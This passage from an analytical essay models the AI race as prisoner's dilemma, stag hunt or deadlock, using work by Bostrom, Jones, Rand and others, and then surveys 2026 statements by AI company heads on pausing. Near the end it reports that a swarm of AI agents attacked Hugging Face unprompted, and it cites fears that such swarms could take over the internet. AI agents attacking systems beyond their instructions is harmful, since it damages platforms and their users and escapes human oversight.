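| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone with a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, justifies a risk of more than one in four. Jones writes that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the gain from living longer.

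Jones finds values of γ at or below 1 unappealing as a guide for society, because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. A developer might still have such preferences. In slides on the same thought experiment, Jones (2025) wonders next to the 33 per cent figure whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk-averse. But his model implies that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for more consumption, and the people who run AI companies are rich. Money alone is therefore a doubtful reason for them to prefer the race at a risk of several per cent, and the prospect of a longer life is a better reason.

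### What a longer life is worth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of these deaths. It would raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived.

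Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Suppose people can expect 40 years of life without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. Launching now then gives a longer expected life than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97 per cent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cut-off would still be as high as one in three.

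These cut-offs apply to a permanent ban. A temporary pause gives up much less, because most people live to see the end of it, and safety research can make the later launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, waiting one year lowers everyone's risk by about half a percentage point. In that case it is better to launch at once, because around 2.5 per cent of people die during the year of waiting, and nearly all of them would have survived a launch.

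In general, let p₀ be the risk today, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400) and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Launching at once is best if

p₀ < (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Bostrom's formulas give the following cut-offs and delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once if risk is below | Best delay if risk is 20% | Best delay if risk is 50% |
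|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A developer with these values can be in a deadlock over a long pause but not over a short one. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, and that racing means launching now. Expected life is then 1,120 years with a launch now, about 1,169 with a launch after a three-year pause, and about 1,076 with a launch after a ten-year pause. The developer would prefer a mutual pause to a race if the pause lasted less than about seven and a half years, and would prefer the race if it lasted longer.

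The same formula explains the disagreement between the two company heads. Suppose they agree that the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, but one can expect to live 20 more years and the other 60. The older one does best by launching immediately, since the cut-off at that age is 32 per cent. The younger one does best by waiting about four years. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want superintelligence earlier than those who are comfortable and secure.

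The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI-capable systems exist, because researchers can then study the systems themselves. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would, then wait some months or a few years before full deployment. A developer persuaded by this would refuse to slow down today but accept a pause later.

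All of this depends on how much a year of waiting improves safety, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI laboratory to explore this unknown. In its scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The laboratory can instead put all its computing power into safety research for a while before resuming development. Because its computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to follow its original development path, and can use the rest for more safety research. Such a policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe and deprives customers of 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, even if safety research is only just productive enough to meet the model's limits on danger and delay. On those numbers, very few people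 who value speed should refuse the pause. But the inputs come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. A developer who thinks safety research achieves little without more capable systems would reject them.

### When future generations count

Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations to later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that this omits what many people care about most, and that even people alive now have preferences about more than their own well-being. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

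A small change to Bostrom's first calculation shows how much difference future generations make. Suppose a developer values humanity's survival, apart from the lives of people now alive, as much as F extra years of life per person, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence. Launching now then beats never launching if

x < 1,360/(1,400 + F).

The cut-off is 97 per cent if F is zero, 49 per cent if F is 1,400 years, 8.8 per cent if it is 14,000 years, and about 1 per cent if it is 140,000 years. A developer who cares about posterity could therefore want a halt at a risk that a developer who cares only about the living would accept. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

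Jones's results are less straightforward, because the effect of putting more weight on the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. When AI brings unlimited consumption but no longer lives, more weight on the future lowers the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent for a γ of 2. When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too. But in Jones's model the death rate never falls without AI. If a pause only postpones the technology by ten years, later generations get the longer lives anyway and have good reason to want the safer launch. The 91 per cent figure is therefore an argument against giving up AI for ever, but hardly one against a delay.

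Some LessWrong readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that a bad outcome could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the models, this would make the worst outcome worse and lower every cut-off. Others asked why ordinary medical research or cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, could not extend lives with less danger. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but thought that medical progress had been slow and that few people wanted cryonics. He also said that he does not consider the narrow focus on existing people the whole truth about ethics, and he states in the paper that he is not advocating any particular policy.

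These criticisms are strong if the question is what society should do. But the deadlock objection only requires that some developers in fact weigh the outcomes this way. Selfish values or a lack of consent to the risk from others wouldn't change how these developers rank P and R, but would matter a great deal for whether the rest of the world should defer to that ranking.

People who value speed can also support some kinds of restraint. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no value. Someone who rejects a ten-year pause because they want to live longer has the same reason to support a rule requiring every developer to pay for safety research.

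### Why wanting to win is not enough

It is tempting to think that developers who badly want to win must prefer the race. But a mutual race also gives the rival a chance to win. Take again the model with payoffs W for winning, L for losing and D for doom, a probability p that the winner loses control, and 0 for a mutual halt. Let q be the chance that a developer gives itself of winning if both race. Then

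P = (1 − p)(qW + (1 − q)L) + pD.

If the odds are even and defeat is as bad as victory is good (q = 1/2 and L = −W), the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out. P then equals pD, which is negative, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt at any risk above zero. Raising the stakes to W = 100 and L = −100 would make each developer far more afraid of being left behind, but P would still be pD. A developer obsessed with victory should then welcome an enforced halt, because the halt guarantees that it will not lose.

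A benefit from the race that both sides share, such as new medicines, can put two evenly matched rivals in a deadlock, even though a wish to beat each other cannot. Suppose the benefit is worth b to each developer whoever wins, as long as the winner keeps control. With even odds and L = −W, P becomes (1 − p)b + pD. If W = 1, D = −9 and p is 1 per cent, the game is a deadlock once b exceeds about 0.09, less than a tenth of the value of victory. At a risk of 5 per cent, b would have to be nearly half the value of victory.

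### Leads and overrated odds

Without a shared benefit, a developer is in a deadlock only if it expects to win more often than it loses. If W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and p = 1 per cent, then T is 0.90 and S is −1.08, and only P depends on the developer's odds of winning.

| Believed chance of winning | P | Compared with a halt (R = 0) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.49 | worse | Prisoner's dilemma |
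| 50% | −0.09 | worse | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 0.11 | better | Deadlock |
| 70% | 0.31 | better | Deadlock |

When the judged risk is 1 per cent, for example, a developer that believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning values the race at 0.99 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.01 × 9 = 0.306. The value is positive for any chance above 54.5 per cent, so quite a small advantage is enough. When the risk is 5 per cent, the developer must believe its chance of winning is above about 74 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, even a developer certain of victory gains nothing from the race.

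If a developer really has a 70 per cent chance of winning, its rival has a 30 per cent chance and gets −0.49 from the race, so the rival wants the halt that the leader refuses. When two developers agree about their odds, one side's chance of victory is the other's chance of defeat, so their values of P add up to 2pD, or −0.18 here, and can't both be positive. At most one developer is in a deadlock, and there may be room for a bargain, because the rival would gain 0.49 from a halt and the leader would need compensation worth at least 0.31 to accept one. This is the kind of issue linkage that Oye described, although the compensation may be hard to arrange between companies or between governments.

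Both rivals can be in a deadlock only if their beliefs about who will win conflict. If each gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.31 from the race, though their combined expected payoff is −0.18. Less overconfidence can also produce a deadlock. At a judged risk of 1 per cent, two equally confident rivals both prefer the race once their estimated chances of winning add up to more than about 109 per cent.

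Developers may also misjudge how much winning is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing overestimates the private benefits of reaching advanced AI first and underestimates the risks. A developer may prefer the race only because it mistakenly expects victory to bring lasting dominance rather than a few good years of sales.

### Relative gains

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the international relations scholar Joseph Grieco argued that a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it if the other side would benefit more, because a partner today may be an enemy later. He represented the state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap.

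In a symmetrical race, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma after this adjustment and does not become deadlock. The two sides' payoffs are equal when both show restraint and when both race, so there is no gap to change R or P. With k = 1, the temptation to cheat in Matrix 1 grows as T rises from 4 to 8, and being cheated becomes worse as S falls from 0 to −4, while R stays at 3 and P at 2.

Unequal payoffs from the halt itself can create a deadlock. Suppose a halt freezes one developer's lead, and this is worth 0.2 to the leader and −0.2 to the developer behind. If the odds in a race would still be even, the race is worth −0.09 to each at a risk of 1 per cent. The developer behind then prefers the race, because −0.09 is better than −0.2, while the leader prefers the halt. So a government that thinks a pause would lock in its rival's lead may be in a deadlock, even though it would have signed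 the same pause if the two had been level.

Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. A gap matters if the side ahead can later use it to attack without losing too much in the war. If war would be too damaging, states can cooperate even when one gains more than the other. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, adds that arming to deter a rival makes the status quo less valuable to the state that arms. For AI, this suggests that a halt is worth less if both sides must keep paying for the means to restart at short notice.

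In an AI race, Powell's question becomes whether a lead would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. If it wouldn't, victory and defeat matter less, but doom matters as much as before. With W = 0.1 and L = −0.1, a developer that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning has an expected payoff of −0.05 from racing at a 1 per cent risk of doom, so it prefers the halt.

Deadlock can thus result from a developer's values or overconfidence as well as from a low estimate of the risk, so calling it a disagreement about risk is too narrow. Anyone trying to change the developer's mind needs to know which of these is the cause. With W = 1 and L = −1, a developer that wrongly gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning would start to prefer a halt if it raised its estimate of the risk from 1 per cent to 4.3 per cent, or if it learned that its rival was level with it and left its risk estimate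 unchanged. News that the race is close would not persuade a developer that wants the cure for ageing and doesn't mind who finds it.

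## What published models of the race assume about preferences

A developer can prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt only if the race offers it something the halt would not, such as an earlier cure for ageing or a better than even chance of victory. Some published models don't allow for such a gain. They can't produce a deadlock with any realistic numbers, so their results can't count as evidence that real developers want mutual restraint.

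### A race that brings nothing forward

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a Rand report for policymakers, model two countries such as the United States and China. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Whatever they choose, exactly one of them develops AGI. The model has four quantities:

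- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later. It is positive but smaller than A.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. It is below one half.

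If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first.

**Matrix 6. Country 1's expected payoffs in the Rand model**

| | Country 2 at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 at baseline** | R = (A + B)/2 | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = (A + B)/2 − c |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The temptation to race therefore exceeds the reward for restraint when

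(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is the report's condition for a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. P exceeds S in both cases, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears the cost c whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its odds.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, so that the left-hand side is 2.

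| c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 6 | 5.9 | 3.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

In every row, R exceeds P by c. In Conitzer's model, a low enough risk produced a deadlock, but here it only narrows the gap between restraint and racing. AGI is certain to arrive at either pace, so two countries that both accelerate gain nothing over the baseline and incur the cost c, which Abraham and colleagues assume is positive. The model also assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, so both rank the outcomes in this order.

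The assumption of shared perceptions matters least. If one country believes c is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and the second in a stag hunt. Both will accelerate, but both would accept an inspector who held them to the baseline. A country is in a deadlock only if it believes c is negative.

The report's appendix dismisses a negative c as implausible, because uncontrolled AGI would then have to benefit both countries. With c at −1, the payoffs are T = 9, P = 7, R = 6 and S = 5, which is a deadlock. The dismissal is fair if c measures only accidents, since nobody expects to benefit from those. But c is the whole difference between mutual racing and mutual restraint, so it must also include every other effect of the pace of development. A government that expects earlier AGI to save more lives than the extra accidents would take has a negative c on balance.

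Adding the value of time to the model also produces a deadlock. Suppose AGI arrives early if either country accelerates, but at the baseline pace arrives so much later that its benefits are worth a quarter less today. With c = 1, R falls from 6 to 4.5 and the other payoffs don't change, so the order becomes T = 7, P = 5, R = 4.5, S = 3. Confidence can also produce a deadlock. A country that expects an even chance of winning at a steady pace but a 70 per cent chance in an all-out sprint values mutual racing at 6.6 and mutual restraint at 6.

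Abraham and colleagues fix the sign of c and count no loss from delay, so the model isn't neutral on the question of deadlock, though they present it as a mathematically neutral way to compare strategies. They conclude that if the United States and China agree that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, the two are locked in a prisoner's dilemma. The only benefit in that comparison is the advantage one country gains over the other by accelerating alone, even though the condition sounds like a description of two governments that would rather race.

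### Returns along the way

The report also includes a version of the model with many rounds, in which deadlock becomes possible. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect a return from their progress so far. This interim return is C for each if both keep to the baseline and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. Abraham and colleagues do not restrict these four values.

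When each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing, multiplied by 1 − p, are

- R: (1 − p)(A + B)/2 + pC
- P: (1 − p)((A + B)/2 − c) + pD

Subtracting one from the other shows that both countries prefer mutual racing when

p(D − C) > (1 − p)c.

Racing is also the better reply to either move as long as F is at least as large as D, and D is at least as large as E. Dividing the condition by 1 − p makes it easier to read, because p/(1 − p) is the number of interim returns a country can expect before AGI arrives. A deadlock occurs when the total extra returns from racing before AGI arrives exceed the loss from the catastrophe at the end.

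Keep A, B and x as before, with c = 1, and let C = 1, D = 1.2, E = 0.8 and F = 1.4.

| p | Expected interim returns | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8.4 | 7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 80% | 4 | 12.6 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 90% | 9 | 19.6 | 15 | 15.8 | 10.2 | Deadlock |

The game changes at p = 5/6, or five expected returns. Two developers could agree on every payoff in the table and still be playing different games because one expects AGI later than the other does.

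Abraham and colleagues focus on the case where C is larger than D. They show that the threat of permanent acceleration can then hold both countries to the baseline when p is close to 1. If D is larger than C, a long wait works against restraint. It isn't obvious whether C or D is larger for real companies. Rivals that release better products more often may all earn more because the market grows, or they may undercut one another and spend the gains on computing power.

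Even in this version, p is the same at both paces, so countries that accelerate together still don't get AGI any sooner. The deadlock comes entirely from products sold before AGI arrives.

### Developers who finish sooner

Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, built a model in which racing does shorten the wait. Two developers must each complete a number of steps to reach market supremacy. A developer that works safely pays for precautions at every step, while one that works unsafely pays nothing and moves s times as fast. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. If the winner has ignored safety throughout, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability h.

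*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates the model with a prize of 10,000, a hundred steps, and earnings at each step that are negligible next to the prize. Two safe developers get 5,000 each after a hundred steps, or 50 a step. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, two unsafe developers finish in 67 steps and each get 75 a step, unless there is a disaster. With a 20 per cent risk of disaster, each still expects 60 a step, so both prefer the unsafe race to the safe one.

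In general, mutual unsafe work pays better when (1 − h)s is greater than 1, or

h < 1 − 1/s.

The model is evolutionary, meaning that developers tend to copy whoever earns more. Unsafe work is favoured if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to work either way, which is true when h is below 1 − 1/(3s). The two thresholds mark off three regions:

- Above 1 − 1/(3s), safe work spreads and is also better for the developers as a group.
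- Between the thresholds, unsafe work spreads although safe work would be better for the group, so regulation can help.
- Below 1 − 1/s, unsafe work spreads and is better for the group. A rule that forced everyone to work safely would make the developers worse off.

The third region is exactly the deadlock region. The middle region contains two games, because T falls below R when h exceeds 1 − 1/(2s).

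| Speed of unsafe work (s) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, unsafe work spreads | Stag hunt, safe work spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | below 20% | 20–60% | 60–73% | above 73% |
| 1.5 | below 33% | 33–67% | 67–78% | above 78% |
| 2 | below 50% | 50–75% | 75–83% | above 83% |
| 5 | below 80% | 80–90% | 90–93% | above 93% |

These deadlock regions are much larger than those in the earlier models, where the limit was often a few per cent. The main reason is that a developer in Han's model loses only what it would have won if there is a disaster. If each developer also lost nine times the prize, the deadlock limit with s at 1.5 would be (1 − 1/s)/19, or less than 2 per cent. The model also leaves out losses to anyone except the developers, so its finding that regulation does harm below the lower threshold refers to harm to developers, not the public.

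When the prize is too distant to matter, the earnings at each step decide the game. Let the market be worth 4 a step and precautions cost 1. Two safe developers then get 1 each, and two unsafe ones get 2 each before allowing for disasters, so they prefer the unsafe race at any risk below 50 per cent. (A later experiment used the payoffs of one such step with no risk, which is why its single round was a deadlock.)

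But customers may find out about unsafe work and desert the developer. If they do so with probability f, the limit becomes

h < 1 − (b − 2g)/(b(1 − f²)),

where b is the value of the market and g the cost of precautions. With f at 60 per cent, it is about 22 per cent. Below it, something odd happens. Take s = 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Against a safe rival, a developer gets 1 by working safely and 0.86 by working unsafely. Against an unsafe rival, whose customers may switch to it, it gets 2.04 by working safely and only 1.15 otherwise. Both therefore work safely and get 1 each, though they would have got 1.15 each if both had skipped the precautions.

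This is a prisoner's dilemma with the roles of racing and restraint reversed. Abraham and colleagues also mention a game of this form in their appendix, but set it aside as unrealistic. The game matters because it shows that careful behaviour doesn't prove that developers prefer mutual restraint, just as a race doesn't prove that they prefer racing. They may be careful only because each fears losing customers to the other.

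Cimpeanu and colleagues changed the network of competition between developers. When a few developers compete with very many others and most compete with only a few, unsafe work becomes less common in almost all the settings they tried. They conclude that such markets need less regulation, and that a regulator could focus on a few influential firms. But the network affects which behaviour spreads and does not change the payoffs in each contest. So two developers in a deadlock would still prefer the unsafe race, even if the network led them both to work safely.

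### Four worlds, none of them a deadlock

Roussel and colleagues, whose model makes the perceived cost of losing control decisive, have two states choose between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Losing control costs both states K. The states may differ in capability, so one can be the frontrunner and the other the laggard. The analysis yields four possible "worlds", defined by which outcomes are stable in the sense that neither state gains by changing its choice alone:

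- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, and both states prefer the pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas in the paper's appendix give Preemption when K is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher.

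According to a footnote, Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. The rest of Preemption does not include deadlock, because the payoffs make a mutual pause better than a mutual race. With even odds, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 and a mutual race 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15K. The pause is better by 0.075 + 0.15K, which is positive even if losing control does no harm beyond the lost prize. Cutting the risk from 15 to 1 per cent shrinks the difference to 0.005 + 0.01K but doesn't reverse it.

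In the rest of Preemption, the two states have different preferences. Suppose the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. A race is then the only stable outcome for K below about 2.8, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma only below about 0.4. Between those values, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did. The laggard races regardless, so the frontrunner races too, although both would rather pause together.

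Deadlock is absent for the same reason as in the one-round Rand model. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in their model someone still wins a prize of the same size after a mutual pause, with the same odds and no penalty for waiting. The model therefore has no way to represent a state's preference for getting the technology soon.

Subversion comes closest to the deadlock objection. If the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning and K is 2, it pauses even if the laggard races, because its lead is large and it fears losing control. The frontrunner would vote for an inspector, since a mutual pause would raise its payoff from 0.51 to 0.88. The laggard would vote against one, because it gets about 0.21 by racing alone and 0.12 under a mutual pause. It prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, but without enforcement it would be racing alone. So even where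 every state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, one of them may have reason to block enforcement.

### Critics who think the risk is high

Other writers reject the prisoner's dilemma because they think racing is too dangerous to be tempting. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace 2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) adds that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. When people reply that the companies are obviously racing, Grace compares them to chess champions who are playing aggressively but are not in a tournament.

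Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence between states is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They think the dangers give each state an extreme preference for cooperation, but note that a mild preference would be enough for their analysis. The analysis would fail if a state had no such preference, which may be true of a state that judges the danger to be small.

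Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do more to address such a state's own view of the race. They start from Matrix 1 and revise it in three steps.

| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border (T = R) |
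| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

For the first step, they list several dangers that would remain even if researchers learned to make AI systems do as intended, including misuse by whoever controls the systems and a preventive war by a country that fears defeat. They also answer the claim that safety research needs more capable systems to study, arguing that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. For the second step, they argue that a winner may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and that rivals can steal models or sabotage the leader's data centres. For the third, they cite the benefits of joint safety work and a lower risk of military escalation.

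Mutual restraint beats mutual racing in every row, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum never consider a deadlock, but their reasons would also apply to one. Making the same three changes to the deadlock in Matrix 2 turns it into a stag hunt. The first change lowers P from 3 to 2, equal to R, and after all three the payoffs are T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. This arithmetic shouldn't carry much weight, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, and an advocate who accepts their arguments may still think the arguments justify a smaller change. The two also leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, so they don't commit to P > S.

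Even if the high-risk critics are right about the danger, that does not show what developers prefer. Grace's point that the AI might win gives developers a reason to want restraint, but it will influence only those who believe it. The critics' view is also compatible with the deadlock objection. On both views the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and each could be right about different developers.

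### From a model to a real developer

Two models can classify the same race differently because they value time differently, even when the developers' beliefs about the danger are the same. Suppose two equally matched developers both think a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, consider disaster as bad as victory is good, and give defeat a value of 0. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with the risk changed to 10 per cent, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 and mutual racing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is 1.5 times as fast and payoffs are counted per unit of time, as Han and colleagues do, mutual racing is worth 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525, and the game is a deadlock.

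We can use models to work out which beliefs and values lead to which game, and to catch inconsistencies, as when someone says that early AGI is worth the added danger but also claims to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. The models don't measure what anyone believes or how much a year's delay matters to them. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, in its account of Roussel's paper, likewise treats whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium hold today as a separate question. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate c for Washington or Beijing, and Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, who do not decide whether a state will race.

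## What developers and officials say they prefer

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his reply: "I think so."

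Her question has two readings. If the other companies would pause whatever DeepMind did, Hassabis was choosing between pausing with them and racing alone, so his answer means R > T, as in a stag hunt. If they would pause only if DeepMind did too, he was choosing between a joint pause and a race by everyone, so his answer means R > P, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. On either reading he isn't in a deadlock over such a pause, provided that he meant what he said and would still agree once someone said how long it would last.

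Few public statements come this close to comparing R with P. Speakers usually discuss how dangerous AI is, or whether their own company or country should slow down alone, and neither topic shows how they would rank a halt that bound everybody. Six months later, Hassabis proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said the other major lab leaders agreed with the proposal at a high level. But a watchdog need not slow anyone down, so he has backed a coordinated pause only in answer to a hypothetical question.

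### Those who would hold back if others did

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, contains the most detailed conditional offer. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. If developers could verify that their rivals had stopped, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier did so too. They added that a single lab could pause at once, but this would mainly change who was in front.

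The reasons Favaro and Clark give imply an almost complete payoff ordering. An effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (R > P). A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe (P > S). The incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues could take the lead (T > R). Together these make a prisoner's dilemma, but Favaro and Clark describe a temptation that developers face in general and do not say that Anthropic would feel it. If Anthropic would not feel it, its own game is a stag hunt. They also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge, and Anthropic's preference could depend on any of these.

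In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went from wanting the option to slow down to calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

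Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone, because the limits on speed come only with coordination. It doesn't include a halt either. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe while training and technical progress continue.

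Amodei wants this slower pace despite having strong reasons to value speed. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, he has raised his estimate of how fast the risk falls during a delay, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile even for someone who wants the cures as much as before.

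He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", terms that suit Anthropic and the United States. A slowdown that preserves a lead benefits the leader more than the country behind, so his preference for it is not evidence of what a Chinese developer would accept.

Amodei is more guarded about an outright halt. In December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warned against the United States delaying alone. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) gave a weaker version, in which a temporary halt "could be worth considering" if other major countries joined, though he doubted it would last. He preferred measures such as national regulation, controls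 on chip exports and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Support for export controls is poor evidence of a wish for mutual restraint, because they mainly slow the country that cannot buy the chips, and a developer in a deadlock would therefore want them too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to a similar position more slowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued for a different approach in the week of Anthropic's June post. In July, the company endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, writing that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". According to *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, when reporters on Capitol Hill asked Altman about deceleration, he rejected the word but told them that pacing was "in everyone's interest", a claim the deadlock objection denies.

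By September, Sam Altman was talking about slowing AI development soon. *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing its development, potentially alongside other labs. A day later, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) described an interview in which Altman urged the industry to put egos and competition aside. He then wrote that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

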